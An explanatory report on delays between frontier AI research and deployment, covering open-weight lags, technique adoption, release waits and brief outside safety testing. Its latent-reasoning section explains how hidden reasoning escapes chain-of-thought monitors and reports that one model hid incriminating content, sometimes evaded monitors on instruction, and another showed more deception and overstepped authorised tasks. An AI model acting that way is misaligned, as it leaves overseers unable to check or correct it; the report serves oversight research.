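# The lag between frontier AI research and commercial deployment, and what it means for the risk of deployed systems

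## The steps from research result to everyday use

New abilities in artificial intelligence reach the public in steps. Researchers find a technique, a developer builds a model with it and gives outsiders access, other groups reproduce the ability, and businesses, schools and public offices fit it into their work. Every step takes time, so the systems in everyday use are usually less capable than the best ones, some of which have never left the company that made them. Lawmakers have begun to treat this gap as a safety issue. For example, the preamble to California's Senate Bill 53, as copied in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, states the aim of watching the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

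A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date, whether or not the public can use it. The definition is relative, so a model can drop out of the frontier without changing at all. California's legislators drew a fixed line instead. Under their law a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. The two definitions can disagree. GPT-5 scored higher than any earlier model when OpenAI released it in August 2025, yet Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, puts its training at about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the California line. (Epoch marks that estimate as speculative.)

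*Release* is the date when a model first becomes available to people outside the developer, even if only to a limited group. *Internal use* is the developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the model is later released. California's rules for the two differ. The state defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but excludes lending it to outside testers. For internal use, large developers must send the state a separate summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, by default every three months.

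An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, are public. Outsiders can use a *closed model* only through the developer's service. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in *International AI Safety Report* that nobody can recall weights once they are public.

*Deployed risk* is the expected harm from AI systems in use outside their developer. Expected harm combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Deployed risk excludes harm from unreleased models, even harm to people outside the developer.

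### One result, four delays

Reasoning models are a convenient example because most of their dates are public. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train it to do this well partly by rewarding answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to math problems.

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models in Epoch AI's record, on 12 September 2024, so the delay from technique to model had ended by then. Its start is harder to date because, although prompting a model to think step by step was already familiar, a company that finds a way to train a model to do so unprompted may not announce the method immediately.

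The wait between finished model and release is easier to date for OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, which the company announced on 20 December 2024 and released 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. The announcement still doesn't mark exactly when the model was finished, because it existed in some form before then and a developer can keep training and testing a model until the day of release.

The next delay is between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that equals it. For reasoning models, open-weight developers adopted the technique quickly but took longer to match the performance. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released the open-weight reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. The length of the delay depends on which closed model R1 equalled. *How far behind are open models?* counts 4.3 months, starting from o1-preview. Bengio and colleagues compare R1 with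 the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier, and report comparable performance on a number of benchmarks (standard tests). On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, R1 scored 139.7 and o1 scored 142.7. The first open-weight model to score above o1 on that index was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025, seven months after o1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, using its own choice of tasks, found that open models still fell short of o1 eleven months after the first reasoning models appeared.

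The last delay, from availability to use in organisations, ends at a different time for each organisation. A bank that wants a reasoning model has to pick one, connect it to its other software, check it against the bank's rules and get staff to change how they work. Even individual use varies widely by country. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

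These delays can overlap, and some users skip some of them, so adding them together would give the wrong total. DeepSeek released R1 while o3 was still waiting at OpenAI, so the wait for release overlapped with the work on an open-weight equal. A firm with access to OpenAI's service could start using o1-preview in September 2024 and had no reason to wait for R1. Imitators can start from a published technique or an announcement, well before they can use the model itself. The developer's own staff can use a model from the day it runs. The total is close to the sum of the delays only for a user who has to go through each in turn. For example, a hospital that may run models only on its own machines must wait for open weights before it can begin its own slow adoption.

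### Lag in months, gap in points

We can measure how far one group of models trails another in time or in score. The lag is how many months ago the leaders were where the followers are now, and the gap is how many points separate the best model of each group today. Epoch AI reports that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points.

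The lag in months has a simple formula. Suppose a follower releases a model on date D with score S, and T is the first date on which a leading model reached S or more. Then

capability-matched lag = D − T

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), applied this to every open-weight model that had outscored all earlier ones on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In June 2026 the newest of these was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, with a score of 51. The first closed model to reach 51 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so D − T is 103 days, or 3.4 months. The best closed model by then was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released a week before GLM-5.2. It scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was 9 points behind the best closed model as well as 3.4 months behind the first to match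 its score.

A different index gives a different answer for the same model on the same day. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* repeated the exercise with the ECI and got a noticeably different curve, at a time when GLM-5.2 had no ECI score yet. It has one now, in Epoch AI's table, and the calculation comes out like this:

| Index | GLM-5.2 | First closed model at that level | Lag | Best closed model | Gap |
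|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 51 | GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | 3.4 months | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 points |
| ECI | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 6.9 months | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 10.5 points |

The lag doubles. (The points in the two rows are on different scales, so the values in the last column can't be compared between rows.) Error in the scores also affects the estimated lag. Epoch's 90% interval for GLM-5.2 runs from 150.2 to 154.0, and the formula gives a lag of 8.3 months at the low end and 6.1 months at the high end. The lag also depends on the kind of ability tested. For hacking skills, it was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

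T can also be wrong in either direction. *How far behind are open models?* points to a winner's curse, in which the first model to cross a threshold tends to be one that got a lucky score. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so the lucky score is more likely to go to a closed model, which makes T too early and the lag too long. Leading laboratories do not always release their best models for outsiders to test, which causes the opposite error. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the true lag for this reason.

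The formula also measures a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up. *How far behind are open models?* asks which date the 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 should be assigned to. Nobody knew in September 2024 how long open-weight models would take to reach the level of o1-preview, and the four-month lag could be measured only in January 2025. Similarly, the 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 does not predict when an open-weight model will reach Claude Fable 5's score.

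Lag and gap are connected through the speed of progress. Suppose the frontier score rises in a straight line by v points a month. It stood at S on date T, so on date D it stands at S + v × (D − T). The follower is at S. The distance between them is therefore

gap in points ≈ v × lag in months

By Epoch AI's fit, the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, or about 1.17 a month. At that rate, GLM-5.2's ECI lag of 6.9 months would mean a gap of 8 points, but the actual gap was 10.5. The frontier moves in jumps, and when it first passed GLM-5.2's level, with Gemini 3 Pro, it landed a point above it. The leading models then gained another 9.4 points in less than seven months, faster than the trend.

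Epoch's average lag for early 2026 was four months, which at 1.17 points a month predicts a gap of 4.7 points, but Epoch measured 8. Most of the difference comes from Epoch's lenient rule for catching up. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores, so a model can count as level even when its best estimate is lower. When Epoch requires the best estimate to be higher, the lag grows to six months and the predicted gap to 7 points.

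The capability gap is the lag multiplied by the pace of progress, so it can grow while the lag stays the same. Non-reasoning models advanced by 6 ECI points a year, both before reasoning models appeared and for a while afterward. At that pace, a follower six months behind is 3 points behind. At 14 points a year, it is 7 points behind, but a chart of the lag in months would not show the difference.

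When an ability grows by doubling, faster growth widens the ratio between leader and follower even if the lag in months stays the same. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by the time a person would need for them. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that length doubled about every 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025, compared with every 7 months in METR's original estimate. A follower seven months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leader can if the length doubles every 7 months, but only a quarter as long if it doubles every 3.5 months.

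### The claim that trailing systems are safer

The strongest form of the claim is that a system behind the frontier is less dangerous because it is less capable than the leading systems, and because people have tested it more and understand it better. Each of these three reasons needs its own evidence.

The capability part of the claim rests on two arguments. The first is that a weaker system can do less damage, whether someone misuses it or it goes wrong by itself. The second is that if a stronger model is already available, a weaker one adds little *marginal risk*, meaning risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Lags and gaps in score are relevant only to this part of the claim.

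Testing applies to a particular model together with its safeguards. When a system has been in use for a year, evaluators, attackers and ordinary users have had a year to find its faults, and its developer has had a year to repair them. The relevant period starts when people get access to that particular model, even if another model reached the same score earlier.

Understanding is broader and covers what people know about systems of a given level in general: what users do with them, how criminals misuse them, and which defences work. It also includes how everybody else prepares during the interval that the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

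European regulators have a formal version of the claim. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary guide to the duties that EU law places on developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI). In their statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, because the law ties "systemic risk" to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Even these providers may, for each risk separately, count a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

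The Code's conditions for this cover capability, testing and understanding, and the developer must meet all of them. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk. The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must understand the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards well enough, foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference between the two that would materially raise the risk. Where information is missing, the developer must leave a wide safety margin. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the assessment it had skipped.

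The claim compares one system with another, but deployed risk depends on more than that comparison. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists reach alongside capability among the things that can raise systemic risk, so a weaker model with far more users could account for more expected harm than a stronger one with few. A model can also be safer than the leading one and still be unsafe. California's legislators allowed for this in the same preamble that spares companies behind the frontier. AGORA's text of the law says that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

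## How long published techniques take to enter production models

A new technique can't affect anyone outside a laboratory until it gets into a model. When the technique comes from a paper, this first delay runs from the paper's publication to the release of a production model that uses the technique, and both dates are public.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 techniques for pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The techniques come from two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the three earlier models they build on, LLaMA, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2. The catalogue dates every technique, which allows a rough measurement of lag, although Barnett compiled it to study how much computing power inventors need.

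### From paper to first use

The median publication date of the 36 techniques is about 1 June 2022, 2.6 years before DeepSeek's paper on DeepSeek-V3 came out on 27 December 2024. The middle half were published between October 2019 and November 2023. The oldest, a way of dividing up work on a graphics chip, is from February 2014, and eight are from 2024.

That 2.6 years is an age, and a technique keeps ageing after a developer has adopted it. The transformer, the basic design of nearly all current language models, was seven and a half years old when DeepSeek-V3 came out, but DeepSeek hadn't spent seven years deciding whether to use it. The time to adoption ends with the first model that used the technique. For eight of the entries, counting only Barnett's five models, it comes to this:

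| Technique | What it does | Paper | First of the five models to use it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Sets how training adjusts the weights | 14 November 2017 | LLaMA, 24 February 2023 | 63.3 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a steady range | 16 October 2019 | LLaMA | 40.3 |
| Rotary position embedding | Encodes the order of words | 3 February 2021 | LLaMA | 24.7 |
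| FlashAttention | Speeds up attention, the step that relates words to each other | 27 May 2022 | LLaMA (in part) | 9.0 |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict several words ahead | 30 April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, 27 December 2024 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeekMoE | Sends each word to a few of many specialised sub-networks | 11 January 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, 7 May 2024 | 3.8 |
| Grouped-query attention | Shrinks the memory that attention needs | 22 May 2023 | Llama 2, 18 July 2023 | 1.9 |
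| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses that memory further | 7 May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 0 |

The lags range from nothing to more than five years, but much of that range comes from the choice of models. LLaMA, the earliest of the five, came out in February 2023, so the 22 techniques older than LLaMA have a built-in minimum lag. AdamW would show a lag of at least 63 months even if Meta had been using it since 2017. Including models outside the list shortens some lags. DeepMind used RMSNorm in Gopher, a model it described in December 2021, which cuts the technique's lag from 40 months to 26. The research group EleutherAI used rotary position embedding in GPT-J in June 2021, which cuts its lag from 25 months to 4.

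The list has the opposite bias for recent techniques, making their lags look shorter. It stops at the end of 2024, so multi-token prediction, published in April 2024, could not have shown a lag of more than eight months. A technique published that same month but first used in a production model in 2026 would not be included. Older entries would show longer lags than newer ones even if adoption had not sped up, so the table is not evidence that it has.

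Grouped-query attention is the most informative case, because its paper appeared after the first LLaMA and because the technique moved from one company to another. Researchers at Google published it, and 57 days later Meta released Llama 2, which used it. Meta gives January to July 2023 as the training period for Llama 2, so training was already under way when the paper came out. Meta's engineers may have been working on something similar or heard of the idea early. The date of a paper is therefore only the date a technique became public, and other laboratories may have known about it earlier.

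The catalogue is also biased towards successful techniques. Barnett deliberately chose techniques that developers had used, rather than ones that researchers often cite. That makes sense for a study of what goes into models, but it means the median of 2.6 years excludes techniques that nobody adopted. We can't infer from it how long a newly published technique will take to enter production, or whether it ever will.

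The catalogue also leaves out closed models, because their developers rarely explain how they trained them. If OpenAI or Anthropic used one of the 36 techniques before Meta did, the true lag is shorter than the one in the table. Any unpublished techniques they use are missing too. Barnett adds that developers tend to cite their own work; for example, DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 techniques traced to DeepSeek-V3. A company can adopt its own invention quickly, so including many such techniques makes adoption look faster than it is between companies.

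### Why some techniques take longer

Trying out a technique often takes little compute. Barnett estimates that about half of the catalogued techniques could have been developed on no more than eight H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Using a technique in a frontier model is a much bigger commitment, because an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one, and the original papers often don't include tests on large models. A developer that adopts a technique that doesn't work at scale can waste a very expensive training run.

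Thirteen of the 36 techniques avoid most of this risk because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently. The model's results should not change, so engineers mainly have to check that the software works. They may still need a lot of hardware for that check. For example, a method for spreading training across thousands of chips is hard to test on only eight.

In *What Actually Works*, Lambropoulos (2025) offers a rule of thumb based on how much other software has to change. It gives about 12 months (up to 18) for a change to the model's own code, 24 (up to 30) for a change that needs new GPU kernels, and 36 (up to 48) for a change to the systems that serve the model to users. (GPU kernels are small programs that run on the graphics chips that do most AI computing.) The rule comes from one practitioner's analysis of language models from 2023 to 2025 and rests mainly on one example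 for each number.

Grouped-query attention is an example of a 12-month lag. While a model writes, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier word in the conversation. Normally each of the model's attention heads, which look up information in parallel, has its own keys and values. With grouped-query attention, several heads share them, and if eight heads share, the model stores only an eighth as much. An engineer can make the change with ordinary matrix multiplication, which GPUs already do well. Most of the lag is spent waiting for the next training run, since a developer usually introduces such a change with a new model.

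FlashAttention needed new kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chip. The standard method of computing attention builds a huge table with an entry for every pair of words and repeatedly moves it between the chip's large, slow memory and its small, fast memory. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit in the fast memory and never writes the whole table to the slow memory. It gives the same result two to four times faster. Early users had to fit the kernels into their own software by hand. Lambropoulos dates the next stage to January 2024, when PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, included the second version of FlashAttention. By May 2024, two years after the paper, new models used this kind of kernel by default.

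The 36-month example is mixture of experts, the general design to which DeepSeekMoE belongs. A model of this type contains many sub-networks, or experts, and a router picks a few of them for each word. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each word. The experts may be on different machines, so the serving system has to send each word to the right ones, collect the results, and spread the work evenly. Lambropoulos measures the lag from Google's Switch Transformer in January 2021 to models such as Mixtral, DeepSeek's and Llama 4, which brought the design into wide use in 2024 and 2025.

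The heuristic measures the time to standard practice, while the table above measures the time to first use, so their figures should differ. Grouped-query attention reached a production model in 2 months and became common in about 12. FlashAttention reached one in 9 months and became common in 24. For mixture of experts, 35 months passed between Switch Transformer and Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023. The techniques fall in the order the heuristic predicts, but the heuristic came from these same cases, so the match is little evidence of how well it would work on others.

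The other entries fit the heuristic less well. RMSNorm takes a few lines of code, but even counting Gopher, its first use came after 26 months, about twice the heuristic's limit for reaching standard practice. Developers probably had little reason to hurry, because RMSNorm saved only a little computation over a method that already worked. DeepSeekMoE belongs to the slowest class but took under four months. DeepSeek had invented it, and by 2024 other engineers had spent years on the software for running such models. The long delay seems to apply to the first technique that needs a new kind of infrastructure, since later ones can reuse it.

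Anyone who uses the research literature as an early warning may have three years to study a new design before it reaches the public, but only a few months to study the next variation on it. They may have even less time to study changes in training, which Lambropoulos expects to spread faster than new architectures. Lambropoulos cites DeepSeek's R1, which gained its reasoning ability through a new round of training on the kind of architecture DeepSeek already had.

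Some techniques don't spread at all, often because they don't suit GPUs, which are fastest when they can do many large matrix multiplications at once. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which attracted a lot of interest in 2024, replace some of that work with adjustable curves that GPUs handle poorly, and Lambropoulos found no large production system that used them. State space models, which process text through a running summary instead of comparing every pair of words as attention does, had mixed results. Pure versions had reached 7 billion parameters by the end of 2025, but developers of larger models had combined them with attention. These failures don't affect the 2.6-year median.

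### Patents and code repositories

*The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024), a study from Nokia Bell Labs, covers a much larger set of papers, including ones that nobody took up. It examines 1,747 papers from 2015 to 2022 on responsible AI, which includes topics such as fairness, privacy and explainability. The study measures how long papers took to receive their first citation in a US patent, and how long code linked to them took to attract its first sign of interest on GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

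The average lag was more than 8 years for patents and about 1 year for code. Septiandri and colleagues estimated these figures using survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that can include cases where the event hasn't happened yet. If a paper from 2020 had no patent citation by the end of 2022, it counts as having waited at least two years, rather than as never cited. This avoids the main weakness of Barnett's catalogue, which includes only techniques that were adopted.

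The patent figure is still unreliable. Only 97 of the 1,747 papers had any patent citation. The oldest papers were from 2015 and the patent data stopped in 2022, so the data could show a wait of about eight years at most. "More than 8 years" is best read as a sign that most papers had not been cited in a patent by the time the data ended.

Patents are a poor measure of this lag for other reasons too. The US patent office typically takes 24 to 30 months to grant an application, and a product may be on sale for all of that time. A patent that cites a paper doesn't necessarily use its idea, since patents cite earlier work for many reasons. Septiandri and colleagues tried to sort the citations by purpose but gave up. Some companies never apply for a patent, either because they publish their methods openly or because they prefer to keep them secret.

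Measuring adoption through code repositories can understate the lag, because a paper counts as adopted when somebody on GitHub first stars or copies its code. That takes one click and can happen long before any business relies on the code, which is often the researchers' own. About half of the papers (860) had code that met this test, but we can't tell from it how many ended up in a product. The lag averaged one year but varied widely, and papers on fairness and accountability could take more than five years.

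The study gives one date that is probably too late and one that is probably too early, and responsible AI may not be typical of the field. A new way to measure fairness doesn't make a model cheaper to run, so developers have less commercial reason to adopt it than they had to adopt FlashAttention.

### Latent reasoning, published but not adopted

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", lets a model do intermediate steps of reasoning without writing them down. Shibo Hao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published the technique in December 2024. It is well known but has still not entered leading models, and many safety researchers are glad of that.

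An ordinary language model produces one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It passes a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, through a stack of layers, turns the result into a single token, adds that token to the text, and repeats the process. A reasoning model produces its chain of thought the same way, so each step adds only one token to the written record, however much information the hidden state contained.

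Coconut skips the conversion to words during part of the reasoning. It feeds the final hidden state straight back in as the next input, and the model returns to ordinary words when it is ready to answer. The hidden state is a list of numbers that can hold more than a single token can, including several possible next steps at once. In tests with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Coconut got about 97% right on a logic task that required planning, compared with 78% for written reasoning. On grade-school math, it got 34%, compared with 43% for written reasoning.

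Models that reason in latent steps are difficult to train. When a model learns from written text, every correct token is already known, so a GPU can process all positions at once. In latent reasoning, each step needs the hidden state from the step before, so the steps have to run one after another, and training then has to work back through all of them to adjust the weights. There are also no examples of correct hidden states to learn from. Hao and colleagues got around this by starting with written reasoning and gradually replacing it with latent steps. Without that schedule, the method lost most of its benefit.

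Developers now use people and other AI models to check chains of thought for signs of deception or forbidden plans. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, describes this as an accidental benefit of a method that companies adopted to improve performance. Latent reasoning, informally called "neuralese", would replace the sentences in a chain of thought with lists of numbers. Researchers can extract some information from these hidden states, but they can't read them like text.

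In early 2026 the leading developers still depended on written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that the most capable models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could not carry out long chains of serial reasoning without their chain of thought. METR based this on information about the models' architecture and on their scores on four benchmarks without reasoning. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March and included models the companies were using only internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). So 14 to 15 months after Coconut appeared, four leading developers had not adopted anything like it in their best models. They included Meta, where most of the work on Coconut was done.

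Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 3 minutes. That figure has been growing, and Redwood Research projects that it will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. The growth comes from ordinary models getting better at reasoning without writing it down, so some reasoning will stop being visible even if nobody adopts Coconut.

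It is too early to call latent reasoning a failure. By Lambropoulos's rule, a technique that changes both training and serving could easily take three years to reach production, and METR looked after little more than one. The delay has still benefited safety, because monitors could keep reading the reasoning that models wrote out. But this benefit will last only as long as developers don't adopt the technique, and a developer that solved the training problem could adopt it without publishing anything first.

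### Techniques that laboratories keep to themselves

The lag can be negative, because developers sometimes use a technique before they publish it. DeepSeek described multi-head latent attention in the same paper as DeepSeek-V2, the model that used it. The table gives a lag of zero, but DeepSeek must have had the technique before it trained the model, when nobody outside the company had read about it. Barnett's catalogue includes two similar cases, the scaling laws that Meta used to plan Llama 3 and DeepSeek's own version of multi-token prediction. OpenAI also worked on o1 in secret before announcing it.

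If a laboratory never publishes a technique, the lag has no start date. Outsiders have to rediscover the technique, work it out from the finished model, or hear about it from an insider. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported, based on an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used a method called recurrent depth in its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

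Recurrent depth, or the looped transformer, sends the hidden state through the same layers more than once before the model produces a token. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from July 2026. The model has 22 blocks of layers and runs each token through them twice, for 44 rounds of processing. Its block weights need about half as much memory as those of a model with 44 different blocks, but the computation is about the same.

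A looped model does more hidden work on each token, but unlike Coconut, it still has to produce the token and doesn't carry a private chain of hidden states from one reasoning step to the next. Raschka points out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the written chain of thought. A model that does more per token may need to write less, but the same is true of a larger ordinary model.

OpenAI has not confirmed the method. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied to the report that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and takes the number to mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some form of looping, but adds that the same number would fit a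 model with twice as many ordinary layers.

Astra's reasoning did become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol over what appears in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The overview doesn't connect these changes with recurrent depth. According to Gizmodo, the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the change to greater intelligence, not "architecture changes". He may be right, but outsiders can't check this without knowing the architecture.

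Raschka traces the technique to the Universal Transformer, which researchers described in 2018. If the report about Astra is correct, the idea took about eight years to reach a frontier model, far longer than Lambropoulos's heuristic would suggest. Outsiders had those eight years to study looped transformers, and had small ones with public weights to experiment on. But OpenAI's decision to use the technique was secret, so they had only two days' notice that a looped transformer might be about to go into wide use.

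Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"*, reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because they expected rivals to copy recurrent depth and develop it further. Rivals can do that without a paper from OpenAI because the basic method is already public, and the belief that it works in a frontier model removes one of the main reasons to wait.

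## How long finished models wait before release

After a developer has built a technique into a model, the public still has to wait for the model's release. Companies publish release dates but rarely say when they finished a model, so outsiders have to choose a starting date for measuring the wait. Their choice can change the result considerably, because pretraining can end long before the fine-tuning that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

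The table lists six models, with the start date that outsiders know for each.

| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, about August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Earliest known date of Q*, its forerunner, November 2023 | Release of o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | About 10 months |
| o3 | Announcement, 20 December 2024 | Public release, 16 April 2025 | 3.8 months |
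| OpenAI's olympiad model | Announcement, July 2025 | Still unreleased on 28 August 2025 | More than 1 month |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Limited release, 7 April 2026 | 1.4 months |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Shelved, September 2026 | Never released |

The table measures waits from different stages for different models, so their apparent decline over time is not evidence of a trend. *How useful is the information you get*, an essay by Buck and Anders for Redwood Research, measures GPT-4's wait from the end of pretraining. OpenAI announced and released GPT-4 on the same day, so measuring from the announcement, as the table does for o3, would give a wait of zero.

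Buck and Anders also give the ten-month figure for o1. It starts in November 2023, when the name of an OpenAI research project, Q*, leaked. The project may have been older, so OpenAI may have kept the secret for longer than ten months. But Q* was a research project rather than a finished model, so part of the ten months was spent turning a technique into a model, and o1 itself must have waited less than ten months for release.

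In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The wait for its release has no end date, but Delaney and Acharya wrote in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) on 28 August that it was still months away. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier, so models don't necessarily come out in order of ability.

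Even a statement from the developer can leave a wide range of possible waits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024. The wait was two to five months if Amodei meant the first version and six to nine if he meant the second. It's also unclear whether he was counting from the end of pretraining or of fine-tuning.

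A wait can end without a release, as it did for GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An average wait calculated from released models would leave out cases like this one, as well as everything built by Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model.

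### What fills the wait

A newly trained model needs more work before a company can sell it. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, describes weeks of fine-tuning for public use. Engineers train the model to refuse harmful requests and to perform better on tasks that matter to customers. They also build infrastructure to make it cheaper to run. A company can let a few thousand employees use a slow, expensive model that answers anything, but it can't offer that model to millions of people.

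Some of this work can overlap with testing. According to the GPT-4 system card, a document describing the model's abilities and the safety tests it went through, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe the models in August 2022, about when pretraining ended. Testing this early gives engineers time to train away the problems testers find, but the public will get a later version than the one tested.

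A developer may also wait for commercial reasons. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its skill at hacking. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares this with 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the full model for about nine months, citing the danger of disinformation. The article suggests that Anthropic had little to lose from creating a buzz as long as its model was ahead of the competition. In an interview quoted by Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same point more sharply, calling it "incredible marketing" to announce a bomb and then sell the bomb shelter.

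Altman runs a competitor, and Anthropic also had a plausible security reason. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and that 99% of them were still unfixed. Releasing the model then would have given attackers the same ability to find them. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed, since both were reasons to hold the model back.

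A developer can also gain by keeping a model for itself. Delaney and Acharya ask why a company would sell competitors a tool that speeds up its own research. Their example is "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its private data for its own engineers rather than for release.

### Waiting time and testing time

Outside evaluators usually have access for only a small part of the wait. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the access periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed, mostly in system cards. Its compiler researched it with Claude Opus 4.6, made spot checks and corrections, and tells readers to consult the original documents for verified information. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) confirms that METR evaluated GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release, but the durations come from the list, so any single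 entry could be wrong.

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, with access starting four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
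| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR's testing period for o3 was 15 days according to OpenAI's system card and three weeks according to METR. Even three weeks is less than a fifth of the 117 days between o3's announcement and its release.

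Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days (four calendar weeks) is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR received GPT-5 exactly four weeks before release, but its evaluation took three of those weeks, and it's unclear whether METR kept its access until release day. The other periods were all much shorter. The period for Claude Opus 4.6 was three working days, 15% of the EU's figure.

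The comparison is a little unfair to developers. Their own staff also test models, often for much longer, and many outside evaluations are missing from the list because nobody published their length. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluators, also gives 20 business days, but for "substantially novel systems", so an update to an existing model may need less time.

Still, the short periods have limited some outside testing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception among other things, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before release, and a second version on 26 January. Apollo decided that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic described the arrangements for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

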